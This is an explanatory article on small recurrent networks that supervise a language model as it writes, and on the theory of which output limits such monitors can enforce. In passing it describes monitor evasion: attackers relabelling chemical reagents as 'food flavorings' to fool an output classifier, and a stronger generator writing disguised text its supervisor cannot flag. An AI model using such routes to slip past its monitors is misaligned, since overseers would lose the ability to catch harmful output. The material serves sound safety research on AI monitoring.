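# Recurrent supervisor networks for language models: how they work and whether they can enforce limits on what a model says

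## What a recurrent supervisor is and where it can intervene

A recurrent supervisor is a small neural network that runs alongside a large language model while the model writes. At each step, it reads the next piece of the model's text or internal activity, updates a fixed-size memory, and outputs a signal that can stop the text, change the odds of the next word, or alter the computation that produces it. The term describes a family of designs. No established system has that name, and most of the closest systems lack one of these parts, usually the memory. Below, "generator" means the language model and "supervisor" means the network that supervises it.

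### How the generator writes

The generator is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each new token it takes the prefix, meaning the text so far, represents every token in it as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) sets out what a layer does to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$. Leaving out some rescaling, there are two additions:

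$$x_i' = x_i + \text{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i' + \text{MLP}(x_i')$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small feedforward network, then processes each position on its own. The vectors each layer outputs are the generator's activations.

The generator uses the last layer's activations to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. *CTRL* (2019), an early paper on controllable text generation, describes how a function called the softmax converts the logits at the final position into probabilities, from which the generator samples the next token. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so three candidates with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The generator then adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the process.

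In this basic loop, the generator never revises a token it has chosen, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. A supervisor therefore has to act before a bad token enters the prefix or soon afterwards.

### Memory of a fixed size

A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a single state vector $c_t$, which it recomputes at each token from the previous state and the new input: $c_t = f(c_{t-1}, x_t)$. The state stays the same size however long the text is, and the network loses any information it doesn't store there. A transformer with full attention stores vectors for every earlier token and can read any of them, but it needs more memory and compute as the text grows. Recurrent networks were the standard for language before transformers replaced them. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), one type, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, still dominated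 language modelling in 2018.

The simplest way to carry memory forward is an exponential moving average, which mixes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the new input into the old average at each token. One variant of *PGuard* (2026), a supervisor from Alibaba, runs several of these averages at different speeds. It sets $\alpha = 1 - e^{-1/\lambda}$ for each, so a token's weight falls to about 37% of its starting value after $\lambda$ more tokens. An average with a small $\lambda$ tracks the last few words, while one with a large $\lambda$ keeps a blurred summary of the passage. In each average, the weight of old tokens shrinks at the same rate whatever the text contains.

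A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, learns what to forget. It computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token and the old state. One gate sets how much of each entry in the state the network overwrites, and another sets how much of the old state it uses to compute the replacement. The older LSTM keeps two vectors, a cell state that holds the longer record and a hidden state that it passes to the rest of the network. It has separate gates for erasing, writing to and reading from the cell state.

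Suppose a rule allows a text to mention a patient's name or a diagnosis, but not both. A GRU or LSTM can in principle learn to retain the information that a name has appeared for hundreds of tokens, while in a moving average that information would gradually fade.

The stateless monitor, at the other end of the family, judges each token position separately. Many of the designs in between are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the generator's activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several ways of turning per-token activations into one verdict, including the last token's score, the mean, the maximum, the highest rolling average and a learned weighting over all tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged a probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, because otherwise one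 token with an unusually high score could get a whole text flagged. The window is also a short memory, though the probe doesn't learn what to keep in it.

Some supervisors are recurrent even though they are not described that way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) derives an update rule for a probe that weights all past tokens by learned attention. With this rule, the probe stores only its current average and one normalising number for each attention head (one independent weighting of the tokens), rather than the whole text. The rule is a moving average whose decay rate varies from token to token, which makes it similar to a gate. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a separate small language model that reads the user's prompt and the response and gives a verdict for every prefix. Of its 24 layers, 18 carry a fixed-size recurrent state and 6 use ordinary attention, so it could be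 classed as either a recurrent supervisor or a transformer.

### Stopping, re-weighting and altering

Stopping the text is the crudest intervention. The supervisor computes a risk score, and when the score crosses a threshold, the surrounding software ends the response. The supervisor doesn't need access to the generator's sampling or layers, and may not need its activations either, since the score can be computed from the text alone. But the user gets a truncated answer or a refusal, even when a slightly different sentence would have been fine.

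A supervisor can act earlier, between the softmax and the sampling, by re-weighting the candidates for the next token. Suppose the three candidates above have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the supervisor estimates that the text will stay within its limits with probability 0.1 if the generator picks the first and 0.9 if it picks either of the others. Multiplying each pair of numbers and rescaling gives 18%, 60% and 22%. The most likely candidate has become the least likely, and generation continues without interruption. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (2023) did this with the 200 likeliest tokens at each step, following a method called FUDGE, to make successive parts of a text follow a planned series of labels. A supervisor can also rule a token out entirely by setting its probability to zero. But it has to evaluate every candidate separately, and because a token is often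 harmless in itself, the evaluation depends on predicting where the sentence will go after it.

A supervisor can also intervene deeper in the generator by altering its activations. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) pairs the generator with a classifier for a desired attribute. At each step, the method computes small changes to the generator's stored vectors for the prefix that would make the attribute more likely, and others that would keep the text likely under the unmodified generator. It applies the sum of both changes, recomputes the next-token probabilities and samples. The classifier has no recurrent state of its own, so it scores the history from scratch each time.

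A version that takes less compute, called steering, adds a ready-made vector to the activations. In experiments on a recurrent generator, *Harnessing the Latent Space* added the same vector to the hidden and cell states at every time step, because the effect of adding it once would fade sooner. But a constant vector does not adjust to what the generator is doing. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* treats steering as a control problem, like holding a room at a set temperature, where the size of the correction depends on the measured error. Changing the activations affects the final text less directly than the other interventions do. It can shift the direction of a whole passage, but it does not guarantee that a particular word will not appear.

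### Noticing a violation and preventing one

Enforcement requires the final output to obey the constraint, but much of the published work measures only whether the supervisor detects bad text. *PGuard*, for example, reads the activations of a frozen generator (one whose weights stay fixed) and outputs a risk score with each token or every few tokens, but leaves the logits and the sampling unchanged. The operator decides whether a flag triggers a report, an interruption or an attempt at steering. The score at position $t$ also covers token $t$, which the generator has already chosen. If that token is on the user's screen by the time the flag arrives, ending the response there blocks only the tokens after it.

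*SentGuard* (2026) closes this gap by holding back each sentence until it passes a check. The supervisor checks the text up to the end of one sentence while the generator writes the next. Checking after every token would allow a faster reaction, but the supervisor would often be judging incomplete sentences. Checking only the finished response would give it the full context but no chance to intervene during generation. Checking after each sentence is a reasonable compromise. The user will still see any violation the supervisor misses, and acceptable sentences will be withheld if it wrongly flags them.

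Three measures of detection are common in the literature. As an example, a supervisor might check 1,000 responses, of which 50 are unwanted, and flag 40 of the unwanted ones and 38 of the 950 acceptable ones.

- The detection rate is the share of unwanted responses that it flags: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags: 38 out of 950, or 4%.
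- F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. Here 40 of 78 flags are correct, about 51%, which gives an F1 of 0.625.

F1 depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 5 responses in 1,000 are unwanted, the same supervisor, with the same 80% recall and 4% false-alarm rate, catches 4 of them and raises about 40 false alarms, and its F1 drops to roughly 0.16. Benchmarks usually contain far more harmful text than ordinary traffic does, so a high benchmark F1 is a poor guide to how many innocent users a system will interrupt.

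### Whether memory adds anything

The argument for memory is that some violations can't be detected from any single token. In the patient example, the name and the diagnosis are each acceptable alone, so a supervisor that sees only the current word will pass both. The same problem arises with instructions spread over several paragraphs.

Even a stateless monitor can use earlier context if it reads the generator's activations, because the activations at each position draw on the entire prefix through attention. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) offers some support for this approach. Its probes read only the final layer of a frozen generator, Llama-3.1-8B, and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks of harmful content, with fewer than 0.2% as many parameters as the generator. Those results cover one generator, and the paper leaves robustness to adversaries for later work.

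The strength of the reply depends on what the supervisor reads. If it reads only the emitted tokens, it cannot use the generator's attention and must either keep its own record of the prefix or reread it. A supervisor that reads activations gets a summary of the prefix, but the generator learned that summary to predict text, and it may not include a convenient measure of how close the response has come to breaking a rule.

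*PGuard* provides a fairly direct test of whether memory helps, because its stateless and GRU variants read the same generators. On responses, averaged over eight text benchmarks, the GRU variant scored an F1 of 0.845 against 0.815 for the stateless one when both read Qwen3-8B, and 0.860 against 0.795 on Qwen3.5-9B. This is a modest advantage for memory, and some of it may come from the GRU's extra trainable parameters. The results on users' prompts are weak evidence about recurrence either way, because the GRU variant pools the whole prompt at once and starts stepping through tokens only when the response begins. Its advantage there was only 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points on the two generators, and on prompts about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction the stateless variant scored higher on Qwen3.5-9B, 0.833 to 0.789.

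### Where the idea comes from

Much of the appeal of a second controller comes from a comparison with the brain. People can usually stop themselves from saying what first comes to mind, and neuroscientists attribute this executive control largely to the prefrontal cortex. An April 2023 forum post, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, likens a language model on its own to a person with excellent automatic language and no executive function. This comparison suggests adding a controller to supply the missing executive function.

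Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has the most developed version of the neuroscientific theory. According to an essay in Asterisk magazine, he divides the brain into a large learning subsystem, which builds a model of the world and makes plans, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and rewards. Circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect the two by learning to predict, from the current thought, how the steering subsystem will react. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but says its details are far from validated, and notes that developers do not train language models this way.

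Several forum writers have tried to apply the scheme to AI. In one sketch, a transformer proposes a few candidate thoughts, each about a sentence long. Small trained components score every candidate on qualities such as honesty and harmlessness, a fixed formula combines the scores, and the best candidate enters the text only if its total is positive. *Human preferences as RL critic values* makes a related case for the critic, the part of a reinforcement learning system that estimates how much reward a situation will bring. It argues that if a critic governs behaviour, developers could align that one component and leave the habits learned elsewhere as they are. A commenter objected that the habits matter too, because a person's reward circuitry would rate heroin very highly, while the knowledge that they do not want it is stored in the rest of the brain. The reply was that habits do control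 much of behaviour, but that the critic trains them and so stays in charge, apart from errors of generalisation.

*Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* proposes that a smaller AI handle all contact with the world and call on the language model for the hard thinking. Its answer to how the smaller AI would be trained is "I don't know". A commenter objected that a wrapper much weaker than the model may not understand what it is approving, while one strong enough to understand needs aligning itself. This is probably the most serious difficulty for the whole family of designs.

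None of these three proposals came with an experiment, and nobody appears to have built one as described and measured whether it restrains a model. The closest thing to a test is *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023), which splits planning among several copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions. One copy, the Monitor, checks each proposed move against the rules of the task and sends invalid moves back with feedback. Part of the motivation was earlier work in which language models proposed impossible routes through a set of rooms, even though they could identify the same routes as impossible when asked separately. The paper compares the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that neuroscientists associate with detecting conflict.

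On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, 31% of moves were invalid when the researchers removed the Monitor, and none were invalid when they removed other modules instead. This is good evidence that a separate checker can enforce explicit rules on a generator that otherwise breaks them, but weak evidence for a recurrent supervisor. The Monitor is a full-sized language model working from a prompt, with no training for the role and no recurrent state (in the paper, "recurrent" means that the modules call one another repeatedly). Its constraints were also easy to check, because each move is either legal or illegal, and the paper includes no test on harmful text.

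## Theory: which constraints a step-by-step supervisor can enforce

Long before large language models existed, computer security researchers asked how a monitor can keep an untrusted program within a rule when the monitor sees one action at a time and doesn't know what the program will do next. Their results carry over to supervisors if we treat each token as an action and each response as a program's run. The proofs assume a monitor that never misjudges what it sees, so they give an upper limit on what a trained supervisor of the same kind could guarantee.

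### Stopping the text

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that can only intervene by halting the program. It described each monitor as a security automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads the program's actions. If the current state has no permitted move for the next action, the monitor halts the program before the action happens. One example policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its automaton has one state for before the first file read and one for after it, and the second state has no move for sending.

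A step-by-step supervisor can enforce a constraint only if every violation is definite by some point in the text, so that nothing written afterward can repair it. Computer scientists call such constraints safety properties. "Never give both a patient's name and a diagnosis" is a safety property, because once both have appeared, no later text can undo the violation. "A response that names a drug must include a warning about side effects" is not, because the warning may still come after the drug's name. If the supervisor halts at the name, it will cut off responses that would have included the warning, and if it waits, the response may end without one.

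Adding a deadline helps only in theory. "The warning must come within 50 tokens of the drug's name" is a safety property, and a supervisor can enforce it by halting the output just before the deadline passes. But the user has then read about the drug without getting the warning.

Some constraints can only be checked by comparing several possible outputs. In Schneider's analysis, whether a program's output leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have produced in other possible runs. Similarly, no single response can break a rule that a model must give the same loan advice whatever the applicant's ethnicity. A supervisor can instead enforce a stricter rule, for example by ending any response that starts to discuss loans, but it will then block many acceptable responses.

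### Withholding and editing the text

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, extended the analysis to monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the constraint, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the constraint. Without transparency, enforcement would be trivial, because a monitor could replace every run with the same harmless output, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

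Ligatti and colleagues proved that under two conditions a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions as well as halt the program. The monitor has to release each action of an acceptable run before it looks at the next, and the program can produce any sequence of actions and stop anywhere. If the actions so far are unacceptable but later ones could make the run acceptable, the monitor has to change them in case the program stops there, and the change spoils the acceptable run that might have followed. A supervisor is in nearly the same position when the response streams straight to the user's screen.

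Most of the extra power comes from delaying output. A later paper, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), describes a monitor that holds back a doubtful sequence of actions and releases it once the sequence is valid. If every run is finite, such a monitor can enforce any constraint that a computer program can check and that an empty output satisfies. Responses are finite, so a supervisor that holds back the whole response could enforce the drug-warning rule, but the user would have to wait. *SentGuard* shortens the wait by delaying output by only one sentence. It can catch problems that become clear by the end of a sentence, but not a missing warning three paragraphs later.

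Supervisors also have an advantage over monitors of arbitrary programs, because a generator normally ends its response with a special token. A supervisor can intercept that token, check whether the warning has appeared, and insert one if it has not. This works even on streamed text, but a supervisor that can only halt cannot do it. *Edit Automata* describes a similar case, in which programs always finish by releasing a resource and the monitor inserts a missing step just before the release.

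A monitor can't hold back an action when the program needs the action's outside effects before it can continue. For example, it can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies this point to language models that use tools. A gate that must allow or block each irreversible tool call as it comes can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because blocking a payment would also disrupt runs in which the confirmation would have come. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

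Re-weighting fits this scheme when it sets a forbidden token's probability to zero, because the supervisor in effect suppresses the token and the generator supplies another. Altering activations does not fit, because it changes the program rather than its actions. Guarantees for altering activations therefore need a different basis. LiSeCo, for example, keeps activations within a region that a linear classifier marks as acceptable, so its guarantee applies to the classifier's score and only indirectly to the words.

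### What a recurrent state can represent

Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, while a recurrent supervisor has a fixed-size memory. Schneider acknowledged that some constraints need a record that grows as the system runs, but expected the policies of real systems to need only modest storage. This seems right for many content rules. The name-and-diagnosis rule needs four states: neither has appeared, only the name has, only the diagnosis has, or both have. A limit of three phone numbers per response needs five states, one for each count from zero to three and one for a violation.

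A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with limited numerical precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata. So a large enough GRU can in principle follow any rule that a finite automaton can, provided it can recognise a name or a diagnosis when one appears.

Rules that involve open-ended counting are harder. Suppose a response must contain as many citations as factual claims, and may give them in any order. The supervisor has to track the difference between the two counts, and that difference has no fixed limit. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can do this and a GRU cannot. The reason lies in how the two networks update each number in their memory:

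$$\text{LSTM: } c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t \qquad\qquad \text{GRU: } h_t = z_t\, h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\, \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $f_t$, $i_t$ and $z_t$ are gates, and $\tilde{c}_t$ and $\tilde{h}_t$ are proposed new values between −1 and 1. If an LSTM sets both of its gates to 1 and proposes +1 for each claim and −1 for each citation, $c_t$ holds the number of claims minus the number of citations so far. A GRU's update is a weighted average of the old value and the proposal, so the result stays between −1 and 1. A GRU can therefore count higher only by using smaller steps, which eventually become too small for the available precision. The LSTM's counter also has a limit on real hardware, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number can register increases of one up to about 16.8 million.

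The difference also appeared in training. Weiss and colleagues trained small networks of both types to recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM was reliable up to 256 of each, while the GRU began accepting strings with one extra b at 39 a's. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. The LSTM still counted imperfectly because its gates did not open fully. Its counter might rise by 0.99 on one letter and fall by 0.98 on the other, and these errors added up on long strings.

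*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, observes that people often treat the GRU as an equivalent of the LSTM that needs less computation. The theoretical gap between them probably matters little for most content limits, since a cap at a fixed number needs only finitely many states. The GRU's failure within its training range is more worrying, because it shows that a trained recurrent network may not follow a rule even when the architecture provably can. Counting to 100 requires only finite memory, so a GRU could have represented the rule over that range, but training did not find weights that did.

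Neither network can follow a rule that requires remembering the exact text of everything so far, such as a ban on repeating any earlier sentence in a response of unlimited length. A state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ histories, and the number of possible histories grows with every token.

### The ideal re-weighting

Probability theory gives an exact answer for how much a supervisor that re-weights tokens should raise or lower the odds of each one. Let $p(x \mid s)$ be the generator's probability for the next token $x$ after the prefix $s$. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if the generator carries on from $s$ without supervision. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $x$ among only those continuations that satisfy the constraint is

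$$q(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, V(sx)}{V(s)}$$

where $sx$ is the prefix with $x$ added. The ideal supervisor multiplies each candidate's probability by its $V$ and rescales, which is the calculation that Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, approximate with a trained classifier.

$V$ also obeys a recursion. The generator has to pick some next token, so the chance of success from $s$ is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by how likely the generator is to pick it:

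$$V(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, V(sx)$$

For a finished text, $V$ is 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. Working backwards from the finished texts gives $V$ for every prefix.

Suppose a generator picks token a with probability 0.6 and token b with probability 0.4. The text then satisfies the constraint with probability 0.1 after a and 0.9 after b. Before the choice, the recursion gives $V = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. The ideal supervisor therefore picks a with probability $0.06 / 0.42 \approx 0.143$ and b with probability $0.36 / 0.42 \approx 0.857$.

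A simpler supervisor might block only the token that completes a violation. To compare the two, suppose one more token finishes the text and is either good or bad.

| Text | Generator alone | Blocking only the final bad token | Ideal supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then good | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.143 |
| a, then bad | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| b, then good | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.857 |
| b, then bad | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

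Both supervisors enforce the constraint perfectly, but the late blocker leaves the probability of starting with a at 0.6. In most of its outputs, it therefore forces an ending that the generator would have produced only one time in ten. In real text, this could mean a sentence that starts towards a forbidden detail and then abruptly changes direction. The ideal supervisor avoids most of these cases by making b more likely at the start. It also preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable texts, so "b, then good" stays six times as likely as "a, then good".

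This holds for texts of any length. When the supervisor applies the rule at every step, each $V$ in a numerator cancels against the same $V$ in the next denominator. A text that satisfies the constraint ends up with its original probability divided by the starting $V$, and every other text ends up with probability zero. Letting the generator write whole responses until one satisfies the constraint would give the same distribution. That would take an average of about 2.4 attempts with a starting $V$ of 0.42 and 1,000 with a starting $V$ of 0.001, while a supervisor with the exact $V$ would need only one.

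$V$ is hard to compute because it depends on where the text stands relative to the constraint and on what the generator is likely to write next. A small recurrent state can track the first exactly if the rule is simple, but the second depends on the whole prefix and on everything the generator has learned. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{470}$ ways to continue a text for 100 tokens, so nobody can apply the recursion directly. Practical methods either train a network to estimate $V$, as FUDGE does, or compute it for a simpler model that imitates the generator, as the later method Ctrl-G does.

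### Where the guarantees fail

A learned estimate of $V$ is rarely exactly zero, and small errors can have large effects. Suppose the text in the example has reached a, and the supervisor estimates $V$ at 0.95 for the good final token and 0.05 for the bad one. The generator gives the good token a probability of 0.1 and the bad one 0.9, so their weights are 0.095 and 0.045, and the supervised generator still produces the bad token about 32% of the time. Yang and Klein accept that their method cannot fully guarantee the desired attribute, partly because its classifier is approximate and partly because the method considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

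A hard rule can sometimes close this gap. If a program can check exactly whether the next token would break the constraint, the supervisor can set that token's probability to zero regardless of its estimate of $V$. The guarantee then depends on the rule, and errors in $V$ affect only how natural the text is. This seems to be the best option where such a check exists, as it does for banned words or a required format. Yang and Klein note that many interesting attributes, including topic and formality, don't allow one.

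Many constraints that developers care about have no exact definition. Even in Schneider's file example, the guarantee holds only if the designer has identified every way the program can send a message. "Gives harmful advice" is much harder to define. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Software can check the recipient against a list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the body contains personal information.

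Ray shows that when a fallible judge makes a single decision from fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate. Combining judges that use the same information cannot beat this limit, and moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. More information can improve the best attainable trade-off and never worsens it. This is probably the cleanest theoretical argument for giving a supervisor memory or access to activations, although it applies to the best possible judge, which training may not produce.

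That limit applies only while the supervisor's decisions do not affect what it sees next. When a supervisor blocks a phrase, the generator produces another, which may be of a kind that was rare in the recordings used to measure the error rates. Ray shows that such measurements need not determine how the supervised system will perform. A generator with more computing power than its supervisor may also be able to write disguised text that the supervisor cannot feasibly distinguish from harmless text.

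A separate problem is that the text can reach a dead end, where no continuation satisfies the constraint, even when the constraint is exact. Suppose a response must close every bracket it opens and finish within 100 tokens. If three brackets are open, only two tokens remain, and each token can close one bracket, the response will fail even though no token so far has broken a rule. A supervisor that checks only for immediate violations can let the text reach this point. A supervisor with the exact $V$ prevents this because $V$ is zero for every prefix that leads only to failure, but a learned $V$ does not guarantee the same protection. At a dead end, the supervisor can stop the text, which leaves a broken response, or return to an earlier point, which works only if the user has not yet seen the text.

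A milder form is more common. The generator's softmax gives every token some probability, so an acceptable continuation usually exists, but it may be so unlikely that the text becomes nonsense. A supervisor that checks only the most likely candidates may miss it.

### Whether the generator can reach the target

The ideal supervisor can only redistribute probability among texts that the generator might write anyway. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask whether a given kind of intervention can bring a model to the desired output at all. They borrow two definitions from control theory, which engineers use to steer systems such as aircraft. An output value is reachable from a starting prompt if some sequence of inputs leads to it. A model is controllable over a set of values if, after some number of steps, the values reachable from each starting prompt are exactly that set.

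Nobody can test every prompt and every input, so the framework relaxes both definitions. It ignores outcomes that have a probability below a chosen threshold $p$ under the inputs tested, and it counts a value as controllable if at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of starting prompts can reach it. For $N$ possible outcomes, the number of samples

$$m \geq \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta / N)}{\log(1 - p)}\right)$$

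is enough to see every outcome above the threshold at least once, with confidence $1 - \delta$. The result needs no assumptions about the model's internals.

The researchers intervened only through prompts. In the main language task, they asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a given formality score between 0 and 1. A second network scored each finished story, and if the story missed the target, the next prompt included its score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the first prompt, none of the models could reach the full range of scores from 90% of the starting prompts within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Even with feedback, the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it.

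Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the share of formality scores within reach rose steadily with size. Precision remained poor. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality. These figures apply to one attribute, one scoring model and one set of prompts, and according to the paper, its guarantees do not transfer to other choices.

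A supervisor that alters tokens or activations could have more or less control than a prompt does, and *GenCtrl* did not measure either kind of supervisor. Controllability requires that some input leads to the target, whereas enforcement requires that no input leads to a violation. The sampling formula is of limited help with enforcement. With two outcomes, safe and unsafe, a threshold of 1% and 95% confidence, it requires 368 samples. If all 368 were safe, we could conclude at that confidence level that unsafe output has a probability below 1% under the tested inputs. This would not rule out rarer violations, or violations caused by a user who deliberately looks for inputs that the test did not sample.

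## How a supervisor is trained

The theoretical results assume a supervisor that always detects violations or computes $V$ exactly. A real supervisor starts with random weights and must learn from examples. In most published designs, developers keep the generator frozen, run it over labelled texts, pass its activations to the supervisor, and adjust the supervisor's weights until its scores match the labels. Much of the difficulty comes from the labels, because safety datasets usually have one per response, while training the supervisor requires one for every token.

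### Inside a recurrent supervisor

The GRU variant of *PGuard* is a good example to follow through one token. It reads the generator's activations at a few layers, which for Qwen3.5-9B are layers 20, 24 and 28. A component called the layer gate gives each layer's vector $h_t^{(i)}$ a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted vectors:

$$s_{t,i} = w^\top h_t^{(i)}, \qquad g_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad x_t = \sum_i g_{t,i}\, h_t^{(i)}$$

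The vector $w$ is learned and shared by all layers. Since the weights depend on the activations, the supervisor can rely mostly on layer 20 at one token and on layer 28 at the next. The developers find which layers to use in a preliminary round of training, in which the gate selects from a larger set and random noise in the scores varies its selection. A learned matrix shrinks $x_t$ to a shorter vector $\tilde{x}_t$.

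The supervisor also needs a starting state. *PGuard* computes it as a weighted average of the prompt's shortened vectors, with weights that depend on how well each one matches a learned query vector. Stepping through the prompt one token at a time would be slow, since the generator processes the whole prompt in parallel. The supervisor uses the average, $c_0$, both to judge the prompt and as its recurrent state when the response begins.

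The supervisor starts from the prompt because some responses look harmless without it. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who told a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which hid the meaning from a classifier that read only the output. But a harmful prompt may also make the supervisor more likely to flag a response that properly refuses it, so the supervisor has to learn when to overwrite its starting state.

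At each response token, the supervisor first computes an update gate $u_t$ and a reset gate $v_t$ from the current token and the old state:

$$u_t = \sigma(b_u + U_u c_{t-1} + W_u \tilde{x}_t), \qquad v_t = \sigma(b_v + U_v c_{t-1} + W_v \tilde{x}_t)$$

It then computes a proposed replacement for the state, $\hat{c}_t$, and mixes it with the old state:

$$\hat{c}_t = \tanh(b_c + U_c (c_{t-1} \odot v_t) + W_c \tilde{x}_t), \qquad c_t = u_t \odot \hat{c}_t + (1 - u_t) \odot c_{t-1}$$

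The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The $W$, $U$ and $b$ terms are learned.

As in any GRU, the update gate sets how much of the state to overwrite, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the proposal. (The update gate multiplies the new value here, whereas $z_t$ in the previous section's GRU equation multiplied the old one.) The classifiers receive $c_t$ plus a learned transformation of $\tilde{x}_t$, so they can react to the current token even if the update gate keeps it out of the state.

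Two updates of a one-number state show how the gates retain information. Suppose $\tilde{x}$ is 1 when a patient's name appears and 0 otherwise, and training has produced $W_u = 6$, $b_u = -4$, $W_c = 2$, and $U_c = 1$, and set every other parameter to 0. The reset gate is then always $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The state starts at 0.

1. A name appears, so $\tilde{x}_1 = 1$. The update gate is $\sigma(6 - 4) = 0.881$ and the proposal is $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. The new state is $0.119 \times 0 + 0.881 \times 0.964 = 0.849$.
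2. An ordinary word follows, so $\tilde{x}_2 = 0$. The update gate is $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$ and the proposal is $\tanh(0.5 \times 0.849) = 0.401$. The new state is $0.982 \times 0.849 + 0.018 \times 0.401 = 0.841$.

The state barely moves at the second step because the update gate is almost closed. A moving average that replaced 88.1% of its value at every token would have dropped from 0.881 to 0.105. The GRU's state still decays, and would be down to roughly a third after 100 ordinary words. Holding the name for longer requires an update gate even closer to zero.

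Training has to find such weights by tracing errors backwards through the updates. If the supervisor misses a diagnosis 100 tokens after the name, the correction must travel back 100 steps to the one that should have stored the name. Along the direct route, each step multiplies the correction by $1 - u_t$. About 0.003% of the correction arrives if the update gate is 0.1 at every step, and about 37% if it is 0.01. Rules that connect distant parts of a text are therefore hard to learn unless the update gates already happen to be close to 0.

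*PGuard*'s moving-average variant keeps moving averages that update at several fixed speeds for each layer it reads, and combines the layers using the current token's gate weights. An attention step then compares the current vector with these summaries and sets how much weight each one gets. The network therefore learns which timescale to use but not what to store, so it can't selectively preserve a particular word. The prompt is easier to process because every average is a weighted sum, which the hardware can compute in parallel.

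*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third kind of recurrence, a state-space model. At each update, it multiplies the old state and the new input each by a factor, then adds the results. The current token sets a step size that controls how fast the state changes. Like the GRU variant of *PGuard*, *ADTGuard* reads a frozen generator's activations, starts from a summary of the prompt and outputs a risk score at each token. It also selects which layers to read for each token.

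### What different labels teach

Suppose a response has four sentences: a harmless introduction, harmless background, a dangerous instruction and a polite closing. With 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, three common ways of labelling it give different targets at the end of each sentence:

| Labelling method | Introduction | Background | Instruction | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the response's final label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
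| Label each segment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mark where harm begins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the final label is the cheapest method, since it works with any dataset that has a verdict for each response. Wei and colleagues object that it wrongly marks harmless openings as unsafe. That is a fair complaint about a supervisor meant to detect harm, but the method does teach something coherent. Suppose 100 training responses share an opening and 30 of them turn harmful. If the supervisor gives that opening a risk of $p$, its average cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for a wrong probability, is

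$$-0.3 \log p - 0.7 \log(1 - p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.3$. The supervisor learns the probability that the text will end badly, which is $1 - V$ for whatever process wrote the training texts. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes the same observation about partial solutions to maths problems: a model trained on whether the final answer is right learns to estimate future success.

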